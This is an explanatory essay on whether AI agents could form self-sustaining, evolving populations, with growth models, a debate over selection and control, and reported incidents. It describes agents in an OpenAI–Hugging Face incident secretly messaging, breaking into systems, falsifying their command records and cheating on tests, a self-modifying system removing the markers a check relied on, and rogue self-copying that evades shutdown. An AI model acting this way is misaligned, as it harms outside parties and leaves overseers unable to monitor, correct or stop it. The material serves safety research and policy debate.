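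Researchers have begun to study a related route, in which a persona passes into later models through their training data. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents 4,536 stories by 12 models to trace "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Each model wrote some stories with the original Bing instructions, some with only the sentence "You are Sydney", and some with no such instructions. If a later model behaves like Sydney when given only the name, it has probably learned the persona from what people wrote about it.

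Commenters on Lopez's essay disagreed about whether "parasite" is a helpful word. One argued that people spread these texts because they believe a conscious being needs their help, and that an account which ignores this belief cannot predict which texts will spread. Another replied that the texts could spread in the same way whether or not the belief was true. These positions are compatible, because even a false belief affects how many people pass a text on, and therefore R. *Persona Parasitology*, a later response to Lopez, asks what the comparison with parasites predicts, which is a better test of the comparison than how well it fits known cases.

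### GPT-4o and selection by users

The personas depended heavily on one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI could withdraw. On 7 August 2025 the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the loss as the death of a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Lopez noticed that posts by the personas became less frequent that month, though new cases continued to appear.

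GPT-4o remained available for about six months after its return. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and on 13 February the company removed it from ChatGPT again, despite renewed protests. A small, devoted group of users had delayed the model's removal, but OpenAI still decided when it would happen.

User preferences had already influenced GPT-4o before the protests, first in favor of flattery and then against it. According to *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI help, OpenAI released a version in April 2025 that flattered users excessively, after people who tested it had come back more often. OpenAI withdrew that version within days because users complained.

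In August, users could choose between models with noticeably different manners, and their choices affected which model stayed available. Heredity is less evident, because restoring GPT-4o kept an existing model running and did not produce a new one. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some of GPT-4o's manner may have passed to its successors through the people who designed them. OpenAI gave no measurement of how much passed on. Whether choices like these amount to breeding is disputed.

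### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose model library Laufer and colleagues had studied. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events to May, when OpenAI was training new research models. It ran many agents at once and meant to keep most of them apart, but they found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and did so.

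OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July after the agents' heavy use made it crash. The rebuild erased the messages, but the people responsible did not yet understand what the board was or why it mattered. On 8 July, agents taking a very difficult cybersecurity test created another board. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and looked for ways to cheat on the test. This led them to attack Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data. OpenAI's security systems raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company then stopped the test runs and locked away the weights of the main model involved.

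METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the main board by 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

Methods and goals spread among these agents more clearly than anything did on Moltbook. OpenAI says the incident happened partly because agents adopted one another's goals. One agent paused because it considered a step unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Some agents read the board and refused to join in, and others objected to particular tactics.

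Agents also improved on each other's work. Several developed increasingly effective ways to falsify the record of their own commands and posted them for others to use. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had used such methods, mostly in small tests. The investigators could see that the methods varied, that agents copied them from each other, and that some spread further than others. But the agents produced the improvements by reasoning about what might work, so the spread of these methods is a poor example of blind natural selection. It does show how quickly useful variants can arise without such selection.

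The agents themselves did not multiply. More of them appeared on the board when OpenAI launched more test runs on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell after many runs ended on 12 July. Like a culture of HeLa cells, the board could continue only while people kept supplying it.

The second board also shows that a behaviour can return after people have erased every message about it, because the agents that built the board could work out the idea for themselves. OpenAI thinks the habit began when it trained models to work in authorised teams and they applied what they had learned where it was not allowed. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The company also found that training had rewarded some complex forms of cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to use them later. Every agent launched from such a model starts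 with the same tendencies, so deleting a board or stopping a run leaves their source in place, and locking away the weights deals with it more directly.

### Whether any AI population sustains itself

None of these cases is a self-sustaining population of AI agents. In *Ecology of AI Agents* (October 2026), Crawley and Tanaka still treat one as a future risk. They count a new member only when another active system joins the population and can help add more. Copying weights to a disk or moving an agent between machines would not count. Recruiting an agent that is already running would, and they give the Hugging Face incident as an example. But recruitment can sustain a population only if new members arrive at least as fast as old ones stop, and in July the supply of possible recruits depended on OpenAI.

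A few months earlier, METR had assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to an online summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the main conclusion was that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments (running without the company's permission) but could not make them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. The July incident is weak evidence about whether agents could resist such an effort. The agents gained access to far more computing resources than OpenAI had intended, but they were trying to pass a test, and neither investigation describes a sustained attempt to keep themselves running after it ended.

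## Mathematical models of AI agent populations

No AI population on record has sustained itself, so predictions about larger populations rest on models. Few such models existed in 2023. In April of that year, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had based a probability of doom above 80% on a verbal argument. Cowen wanted a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics.

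Cowen asked for a model that lets AI evolve to please people, because people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on. Cowen also wanted the model to let people use principal-agent contracts, in which an employer who cannot watch everything a worker does ties pay to results. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would then act against shirking.

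Researchers have since built several such models, most of them in 2026. Some predict whether a population of agents will grow, and others predict which kinds of agent will be favoured by selection.

### When a population of agents grows

Crawley and Tanaka adapted a growth equation from ecology. Suppose that $N$ agents each try to add new agents without help. An attempt takes time $\tau$ and succeeds with probability $q$, and a success adds $\kappa$ agents on average. Over the same period the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its members, because their budgets run out, their passwords expire or defenders shut them down. The expected gain is $\kappa q N$ and the expected loss is $\mu N$, so

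$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

The population grows if $q$ is above $\mu/\kappa$, or equivalently if the reproduction number $R = \kappa q/\mu$ is above 1. This threshold does not depend on the population's size. If $q$ is too low, a thousand agents will die out just as ten would, though they will take longer.

Collaboration changes this. Suppose that all $N$ agents work on a single attempt, which succeeds with probability $p(N)$, and that a success lets the population add $\kappa N$ agents. Then

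$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N[\kappa p(N) - \mu]$$

and the population grows if $p(N)$ is above $\mu/\kappa$. If larger groups succeed more often, the result can be a strong Allee effect like the spongy moth's, with a critical size that a population must exceed in order to grow.

To work out how $p(N)$ rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching sequences of actions. Searching one step deeper solves a constant share of the cases that are still unsolved, but multiplies the work by a constant. If the agents divide the work without waste, the chance of failure falls as a power of the group's size:

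$$1 - p(N) = (1 - p_1)\,N^{-\beta}$$

Here $p_1$ is the success probability of a single agent, and $\beta$ measures how much collaboration helps. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $\mu/\kappa$ gives the critical size:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \left(\frac{1 - p_1}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

As an example with invented numbers, let $\kappa$ be 0.5 and $\mu$ be 0.1, so that growth requires a success probability above 0.2. Let a lone agent succeed 5% of the time and let $\beta$ be 0.05, so that $p(N) = 1 - 0.95N^{-0.05}$. The critical size is then $(0.95/0.8)^{20}$, or about 31 agents. A group of 10 shrinks by about 2.3% per period and a group of 100 grows by about 2.3%, although the agents in both groups are equally capable.

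The critical size is very sensitive to the loss rate. If defenders removed agents twice as fast ($\mu = 0.2$), it would rise from 31 to about 9,800. With $\beta$ at 0.05, doubling a group cuts its failures by only 3.4%, so the group must be far larger to make up for the extra losses.

### Scarce resources and rising losses

The equation sets no upper limit on growth, because $\kappa$ stays the same however many agents there are. Real agents would run short of vulnerable machines, stolen passwords or graphics processors. If the same example has room for only 10,000 agents, and $\kappa$ falls in proportion as the places fill, the critical size barely changes, from 31 to 32, but growth stops at about 4,700 agents. Scarcity therefore limits the population's final size but does little to prevent runaway growth from starting.

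Crawley and Tanaka also assume that each success adds agents in proportion to the group's size. That would be reasonable if the group had stolen an administrator's password for a whole data centre, since every member could use it to start copies, but less so if the group had broken into only one machine. If each success added a fixed number of agents, growth per member would fall as the group grew, and the critical size in the example would disappear. This assumption matters as much as the more obvious one about resources, and the evidence for it is no better.

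The loss rate probably isn't constant either, because a large population is easier to notice. People noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded the machines it infected. With the invented numbers, 1,000 agents would grow by about 6.4% per period if $\mu$ stayed at 0.1, but would shrink by 3.6% if the size of the population doubled $\mu$ to 0.2. The loss rate could also fall as the population grows, if agents warned one another about defenders or restarted copies that had been shut down.

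### Why trials of small groups can mislead

If a small population of agents shrinks in a laboratory test, that is weak evidence that a large deployment would shrink too. Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time and growth requires 20%. With $\beta$ at 0.035, the critical size is about 463. The test would look safe, but launching 1,000 identical agents would put the population above the threshold from the start, without any agent becoming more capable or the population first having to grow to 463.

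Tests of AI agents involve much smaller groups than deployments do. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

Small trials can also make large groups look more dangerous than they are. Crawley and Tanaka recalculated their example with less efficient teamwork. If agents duplicate some of one another's work, the critical size could rise from 463 to about 1,700. If a shared communication channel becomes congested, the population might grow only between about 760 and 2,600 agents and shrink at any other size. If the useful work levels off as agents are added, and $\beta$ is below about 0.026, the population shrinks at every size. All these versions give the same result at 16 agents, so a test at that size can't show which one is correct.

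Crawley and Tanaka therefore want laboratories to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure how their success changes, and estimate the critical size again for each new model. These tests would need strong containment because a group large enough to reveal the critical size could also exceed it.

### Copies that fail together

The growth equation spreads losses evenly over time, but copies of one model share their weights and often their infrastructure. A newly discovered flaw, a power failure or a decision by one hosting company can stop all of them at once. Losing many copies at once does more damage to a lineage than losing the same number gradually.

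In another invented example, a lineage grows by 10% in 19 generations out of 20 and loses 90% of its copies in the other, so its average growth is 5% per generation. If a twentieth of the copies suffered the 90% loss in each generation while the rest grew, the lineage would reach about 2.65 times its starting size after 20 generations. But if every copy suffers the loss in the same generation, the lineage ends at $1.1^{19} \times 0.1$, or about 61% of its starting size. Growth compounds, so long-run success depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor, which one very bad generation can make negative.

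*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what selection favours in these conditions. An instance can put all its resources into making more copies, or spend some of them on a service to people and make fewer copies in ordinary times. After a shared failure, however, people may choose to restore the instances that helped them, so having some helpful members can help a lineage survive.

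In the simplest case, instances cannot restore themselves and people restore only the helpful ones. Let $z$ be the chance of a shared failure in a generation, $c$ the share of an instance's resources that helping costs, and $f$ the share of instances that help. Apart from a constant, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

$$z \ln f + (1 - z)\ln(1 - cf)$$

A lineage's long-run growth is highest when the share of instances that help, $f$, equals $z/c$, where $z$ is the share of generations with a failure and $c$ is the cost of helping. If $z$ is larger than $c$, growth is highest when every instance helps. With failures in 5% of generations and a cost of 10%, selection favours a lineage in which half the instances help. A lineage with no helpful members dies out at the first failure. The instances need not care about people or foresee a failure, because lineages with the right mix leave more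 copies in the long run.

### Can people select for helpful AI?

Lo and Zhao's result partly supports Cowen's hope that AI would evolve to please, but it also shows how easily that could fail. Suppose that shared failures occur in 2% of generations and helping carries a 10% penalty. Even if instances could not restore themselves, people would have to tell helpful instances from selfish ones about 86% of the time for selection to favour any help. Even if people always told them apart correctly, selection would stop favouring help once a lineage's own ability to recover reached about a fifth of what people could provide.

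Both conditions could fail over time. AI systems might invest in their own recovery, and a growing population would have to share limited human assistance. Judging which systems are helpful also takes effort but benefits everyone, so people have a reason to leave it to others.

The model represents something like Cowen's contracts as rewards in ordinary times. If people tell helpful instances from selfish ones correctly 90% of the time, they reward helpful instances in 90% of cases and selfish ones in 10%. A reward worth 12.5% of an instance's normal output would then make up for the 10% it loses by helping, and selection would favour help from every instance.

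Punishment is harder to get right. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, and a selfish system can look helpful at some sacrifice to itself. Genuinely helpful systems win only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a punished system's copies. If the penalty is smaller, openly selfish systems do better. If it is larger, pretenders do better, because evaluators sometimes penalize helpful systems by mistake but never penalize successful pretenders.

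The level of helpfulness that selection favours may also be too low for people to survive. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that started from the same point and differed only in when failures occurred. Within ten human generations, helpfulness reached the level required for human survival in 52% of the simulations. In the model, AI can drive people to extinction only if it can recover from failures without them. AI that needs people to recover would be harmed more by each failure as the human population declined.

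*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) builds Cowen's first idea into a different model, in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each successor receives. Average fitness doesn't necessarily rise, because a system may design worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of producing a line of successors just like itself, average fitness converges on the highest reachable level. If deceiving human evaluators gets a system extra computing power, selection favours deception along with real ability. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, but these might not be enough, because Ofria's Avida programs evolved ways past an objective test.

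Mohseni (2026) uses bargaining theory to make a more pessimistic argument in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. An AI population that does not care about people would leave them as well off as they were before AI only while it needed what they supply, or while they could impose losses on it that were large relative to what it could produce. A contract with such a population would last only as long as people had that kind of leverage.

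Caring about people might not last either. If variants that keep more resources spread faster, a selfish variant that gives people nothing will replace a caring one that gives them a share, unless the expected punishment is at least as large as that share. Suppose that caring variants give up 20% of their resources, and that monitors catch half of the selfish variants and take 80% of what they have. The expected punishment is 40%, so selfish variants die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less reliable as selfishness spreads. By Mohseni's formula, selfish variants in this invented example would take over once they made up more than half the population.

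These conclusions depend on their assumptions. For now, companies usually copy the models that customers pay for, so a model that kept everything for itself would be copied less. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire such a model as a punishment, so Mohseni and Cowen disagree mainly about how long people will be able to make that decision. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, another mathematical model from 2026, predicts that too little governance permits domination or collapse and that too much holds back development.

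### Selection, learning and deliberate search

AI could also adapt much faster than living things. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population to adjust to a change. In each generation of its model, the environment is in one of two states, and only individuals whose action suits that state leave copies. A lineage whose members all chose the action suited to the likelier state would die out the first time the other state occurred. The most successful lineage divides its members between the two actions in proportion to the probability of the state each action suits.

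In the main example, the chance of one state rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new 60–40 division, and the rest follow the old one. The table gives the average number of generations the population takes to recover 99% of the growth it lost through the change.

| Type of evolution | What happens in each generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The better-adapted lineage outgrows the other | 145 |
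| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, closing a tenth of the gap, and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It also tries a new variant, which closes up to half of the gap before learning begins | 6 |

Selection alone is slow because the better-adapted lineage starts out rare. With an advantage of about 8% per generation, it needs about 114 generations to become as common as its competitors. If no agent started with the right division, there would be nothing to select, whereas learning would still succeed. The figures depend on the chosen rates of learning and search, and with very slow learning the Lamarckian population might have no lasting advantage over the Darwinian one.

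AI agents can already do something like agent-directed search, as the Toronto agents did when they rewrote parts of their code after failed attempts. But the model assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that an evaluator can pick the best. Lo and Zhao also examined the case where the evaluator has the wrong target. The agents approach that target just as quickly, and sooner if they try more variants, so their scores keep improving while their behaviour stays wrong.

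The Darwin Gödel Machine is an AI system that modifies its own code. When researchers checked whether it falsely claimed to have used its tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on. In the model, natural selection eventually corrects such errors, because it acts on how many copies each lineage actually leaves. If the wrong target is close to the right one, the correction can take a very long time.

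### METR's early estimate of scale

Before any of these models existed, METR had tried to estimate how large a rogue population could become. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes found no decisive barrier to self-copying agents reaching the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. Their estimate started with revenue from business email scams, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments. Agents that captured 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could use the money to buy processors through shell companies, and hide the machines at many separate sites.

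In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, the income would raise $\kappa$ and the hiding would lower $\mu$. METR estimated how large such a population might become if everything went well for it, but gave no probability that this would happen.

Agents have become much more capable since then. In laboratory tests in 2026, they broke into poorly protected machines and started copies of themselves there, so a population might obtain some of its computing power without earning money first. Researchers also understand better why an agent might do this. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a commentary on METR's 2026 study of rogue deployments inside AI companies, notes that training rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. An agent could therefore seize extra computing power just to finish a task.

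However, no large rogue population has appeared. *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, describes self-copying AI systems spreading from mid-2026. A commenter argued that models of roughly human ability would need so much computing power that at most a few million could run. That is close to the top of METR's range, but both figures are informed guesses.

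### Which parameters researchers have measured

The best-measured quantity is the chance that a single agent's attempt succeeds, but it has been measured only against weak, undefended targets. Taken at face value, the Toronto team's success rates of 44% for taking over a machine and 88% for then starting a copy make $\kappa q$ about 0.39. The population would then grow unless it lost more than 39% of its members in the time an attempt took.

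Evidence on collaboration is thinner. Crawley and Tanaka fitted $\beta$ to OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. They found a $\beta$ of 0.025 to 0.069 on a test of exploiting known software flaws, depending on how much reasoning the agents did, and 0.11 to 0.33 on a test of finding information on the web. Neither test involved adding new agents, and many different curves would fit three points. With the other invented numbers from the first example, the range for software flaws alone would put the critical size between about 12 and about 970 agents.

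Crawley and Tanaka also measured how much text the groups produced, as a rough guide to how much work they did. On the software test, 16 agents produced only about four and a half times as much text as one agent. A study by Zhihao Zhan and colleagues found that success at reproducing software rose with the number of agents, up to 1,024, but more and more slowly.

Researchers have not measured most of the other quantities in these models. Lo and Zhao say that the frequency of shared failures, the accuracy of human judgement and the ability of AI systems to recover by themselves are difficult to estimate, and they present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nor has anyone measured a loss rate for AI agents at large. The nearest figure, the ten-day median for detecting an intrusion, comes from ordinary computer security. A laboratory can measure how often agents succeed,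 but their loss rate depends on how quickly defenders elsewhere notice them and shut them down.

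## Arguments over whether the precedents apply to AI agents

Laboratory tests cannot show how quickly defenders elsewhere would remove self-copying agents, so people who predict what such agents would do often compare them with living things or computer worms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further one. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, distinguishes analogies used to make predictions from those used to supply concepts. Calling AI "feral" only supplies a concept, but predicting that AI agents will overrun the internet because toads overran northern Australia requires a reason to think the two cases work alike.

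The philosopher Mary Hesse studied what makes an analogy fruitful in a 1966 book on scientific models. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she thought that a fruitful analogy matches similar parts, and that causal relations connect the parts on each side. One of her examples was sound and light, where loudness corresponds to brightness and echoes to reflections. Physicists once inferred that light, like sound, must travel through a medium. They were wrong. Sound needs a medium only because it is a vibration of matter, which light is not.

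Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) turned this idea into two requirements. The shared feature must have produced the result in the known case, and no known difference may stop it from doing so in the new case. An analogy can meet these requirements for one result but not for another. Toads spread because each left more than one surviving descendant on average, and any replicator that does the same will also spread. But whether AI agents would become selfish, as many evolved animals are, depends on the kind of selection acting on them.

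### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks argues from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may come to dominate AI development because competition wears down safety measures. Selfish behaviour here means anything a system does that spreads its own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. For example, a male lion often kills cubs fathered by a rival, which makes their mother ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would leave fewer copies and soon disappear.

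Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agents have more options, so Hendrycks expects them to do better and other companies to copy them. Similarly, an agent that is easy to switch off will probably disappear sooner than one that a firm has built into its daily operations. Agents that are willing to break the law or hard to switch off could therefore become common without anyone wanting them to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish even if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

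Hendrycks thinks competition is already eroding safety. He contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following rules that people could inspect, with today's language models, which can do far more but which their makers understand far less and whose abilities were not all planned. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but that is different from selecting for selfishness, since an opaque system may still do what its users want. His example of Google's Chrome displacing Internet Explorer fits the argument even less well, because users had found the older browser slow and unreliable, and competition favoured the product that served them better.

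### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks's conclusion relies on a narrower meaning of natural selection, in which nobody controls reproduction. Selfishness is likely in that case. When people control reproduction, the result depends on what they want, and in many breeds of dog they have wanted obedience. Owners often kill dogs that attack people or stop them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. In Bartha's terms, wild animals became selfish because copying was unequal and no breeder controlled it, but AI has had breeders so far.

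Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition between companies amounts to blind selection. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish dangerous airlines. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics once expected competition to erode its safety.

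The comparison with airlines is also an analogy and has to pass the same test. Competition made flying safer because crashes are public, investigators can usually find the cause, and the airline suffers for it. A company whose AI agent had a slight tendency to copy itself onto customers' machines might face no such pressure until the copies did visible harm. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than older technologies because it can fail in too many ways for regulators to list and engineers don't fully understand how it works.

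An AI system that knew how people were selecting it could also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this explanation is close to circular, because it assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their objection works well against accounts of deliberate scheming, but deceptive behaviour can also evolve without a motive. Ofria's Avida programs evolved to behave differently under test, though they had no intentions to hide. Boudry and Friederich would still ask how such a trait could build up over many generations of AI without designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria did notice it in his programs, but the first attempt to fix the test was not enough.

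### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, warns that selfish replication in open environments leads to cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems. Tierra is a clear example. The paper also argues that breeding AI could end in a loss of control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers have mostly bred animals for traits that do not affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape.

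The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability, and the programs have not become harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so getting better at chess gives it no new way to resist its owner. An AI agent that gets better at programming may also get better at breaking into computers. The chess example shows that ability does not automatically bring a desire to dominate, which is Boudry's main point, but it is much weaker evidence that people would stay in control of an agent that someone had instructed to spread.

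Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also think the domestication reply assumes a central breeder. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, and each user, company or criminal may favour different traits. They consider this closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of farmers shaped crops without a central plan. He thinks such varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve in the same dangerous direction. If some people breed AI to be addictive or to attack computers, he argues, the harm still comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes.

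Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither is enough to predict which traits will spread. People can favour a trait without intending to, which Darwin called "unconscious selection". GPT-4o's flattery may be an example, since users returned to a version that many people then found too flattering. The prediction depends on whether the people doing the selecting can see a trait and care about it. A breeder who cannot see a dangerous trait may spread it, just as blind selection would.

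Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter that PNAS published in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) emphasise that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they could miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose that a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tested it on 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, yet a billion uses would produce about 10,000 failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by their appearance and behaviour with no knowledge of genetics. That is true, but Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Growers could stop planting those potatoes, but shutting down an AI agent might not work if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

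Müller and colleagues also point to the Fudan and Palisade experiments, in which agents copied themselves without an explicit request or by breaking into other machines. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability but say it could make an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry's response does not discuss these experiments. The experiments weaken any claim that self-copying agents are far off, but they do not show that AI has gone feral, because researchers built the targets and chose the tasks.

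Müller and colleagues want governments to act before the danger is certain, and appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. For example, several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although according to Boudry COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry allows that a special rule for irreversible catastrophes might be justified, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

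Hendrycks, Boudry, Friederich and the PNAS team all think that AI systems reproducing and competing without human control would be dangerous. Boudry even thinks that someone will probably release such a system one day, by accident or on purpose. The two sides disagree about how close this is and whether people could contain it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry pointed out that the virus behind COVID came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant only that regulation could have reduced a known danger.

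### Partial control and resistance

The PNAS team also warns that controls on AI reproduction will favour systems that can evade them, unless the controls are perfect. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this with bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, and cancer treatment can likewise favour resistant cells. The team therefore wants central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

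Controls do favor evasive variants, but focusing on this can make strong, imperfect controls sound worse than they are. Stricter controls give an evasive variant a larger advantage, but they also leave fewer copies in which one could arise. Suppose that 100 agents escape, that each agent makes two copies before it is lost, and that defenders delete 60% of new copies before they can reproduce. The reproduction number (R) is then 0.8, and the agents and their descendants make about 1,000 copies before dying out. If one copy in 10,000 has a change that lets it evade deletion, the chance of at least one such copy is about 10%. If defenders delete 99% of new copies instead, only about 204 copies are made and the chance falls to 2%, even though an evasive copy would have a hundredfold advantage over the others rather than a 2.5-fold one.

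Controls that leave R above 1 are the most dangerous, because the lineage keeps producing variants until one evades the controls. Imperfect control can still succeed. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, and no strain evolved that could spread despite the vaccine. Such success is rare, since Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated.

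The calculation assumes that evasive variants arise by chance. If agents can work out how to evade deletion, evasion depends less on the number of copies and more on how capable each one is. A program that never varies could not evolve evasion, though weak controls might still let it spread.

### Rana and Singh's thresholds

Rana and Singh think regulators need a way to tell when an AI deployment has become able to evolve, whatever name they give to its current state. They propose checking five properties:

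- Replication: whether the system can create new instances of itself.
- Heredity: whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Variation: whether the system can rewrite, retrain or merge its parts.
- Selection: whether rewards, popularity or evasion of controls affect which versions last.
- Access: whether the system can reach web browsers, cloud computers, robots or similar resources.

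This would separate cases that "domesticated" and "feral" lump together. Code Red had replication and access but almost no variation. Model families on Hugging Face have heredity, variation and probably selection, but people make all the copies. The Toronto agents had replication and access, could rewrite parts of their own code, and passed on some information. Nobody has shown that selection acted on those changes.

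Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that cover prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Before release, developers would have to show that an agent could not rent cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and that they could revoke each variant and shut it down. These rules would be easier to enforce for a service that a company runs itself than for an open-weight model, which anyone can run without keeping records. Rana and Singh also do not say how much of each property is too much. An agent that saves notes for its next session has some heredity, and banning that would rule out many ordinary products.

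### Variation by design

People and AI systems can change AI on purpose, whereas tumours and toads vary by accident. Boudry and Friederich argue that this makes AI evolution less Darwinian, because engineers have some idea of what a change will do. That weakens predictions about AI's drives that assume blind selection, but it does not make adaptation slower. Lo and Zhao note that Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin foresaw in 1991 that artificial organisms might take control of their own evolution, which would then be much faster than biological evolution.

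Accidental variation holds living things back in another way too. Harris explains that when mutations are frequent, the design whose best members reproduce fastest may lose to a slower one that tolerates errors better, an effect known as "survival of the flattest". In a simple version of the model, where designs can vary in two dimensions, a design's long-run growth factor is

$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(1 + \frac{\nu}{2} - \sqrt{\nu + \frac{\nu^2}{4}}\right)$$

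Here $f_{\max}$ is the number of copies that a flawless instance of a design leaves, and $\nu$ measures how large mutations are compared with the changes that the design can tolerate. A fragile design with an $f_{\max}$ of 4 and a $\nu$ of 1 grows by a factor of about 1.5 per generation. A sturdier design with an $f_{\max}$ of 2 and a $\nu$ of 0.01 outcompetes it, growing by a factor of about 1.8 per generation.

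A system that can copy itself exactly, and change only when it chooses to, could keep a fragile but highly successful design that random mutation would ruin. In Harris's model of self-designing AI, the most successful lineages are therefore those whose members are best at designing successful descendants, even if some generations do worse.

Deliberate search also has limits. Lo and Zhao find that trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but each additional variant helps less. On the easiest problems, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 about doubles the gain. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. A large population of agents would therefore not necessarily adapt much faster than a small one, even with plenty of computing power.

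Worms improved only when a person rewrote them, whereas the Toronto agents devised new attacks themselves. The history of worms is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI agents could adapt, although it shows how much damage a program can do without adapting.

### Traits shared across lineages

In the textbook picture of evolution, organisms inherit traits only from their parents, whereas AI developers also borrow from rivals, merge models and publish their methods. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when lineages mix this much, because an improvement in one lineage spreads to others and so gives the first no lasting advantage. This is a good reason not to expect a single AI "species" to win by out-reproducing the others.

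Code sharing among AI agents is not a reason to expect controls to last longer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. Weedy rice gained herbicide resistance from cultivated rice in a similar way. The article also describes the PNAS team's suggestion that a language model could predict what it needed in order to replicate, then find code that meets that need. It makes little difference to defenders whether agents inherit a way around a control or copy it. However, defenders can sometimes watch or close the channel through which agents share code, as GitHub did when it removed Shai-Hulud's infected packages.

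### Hardware and identical copies

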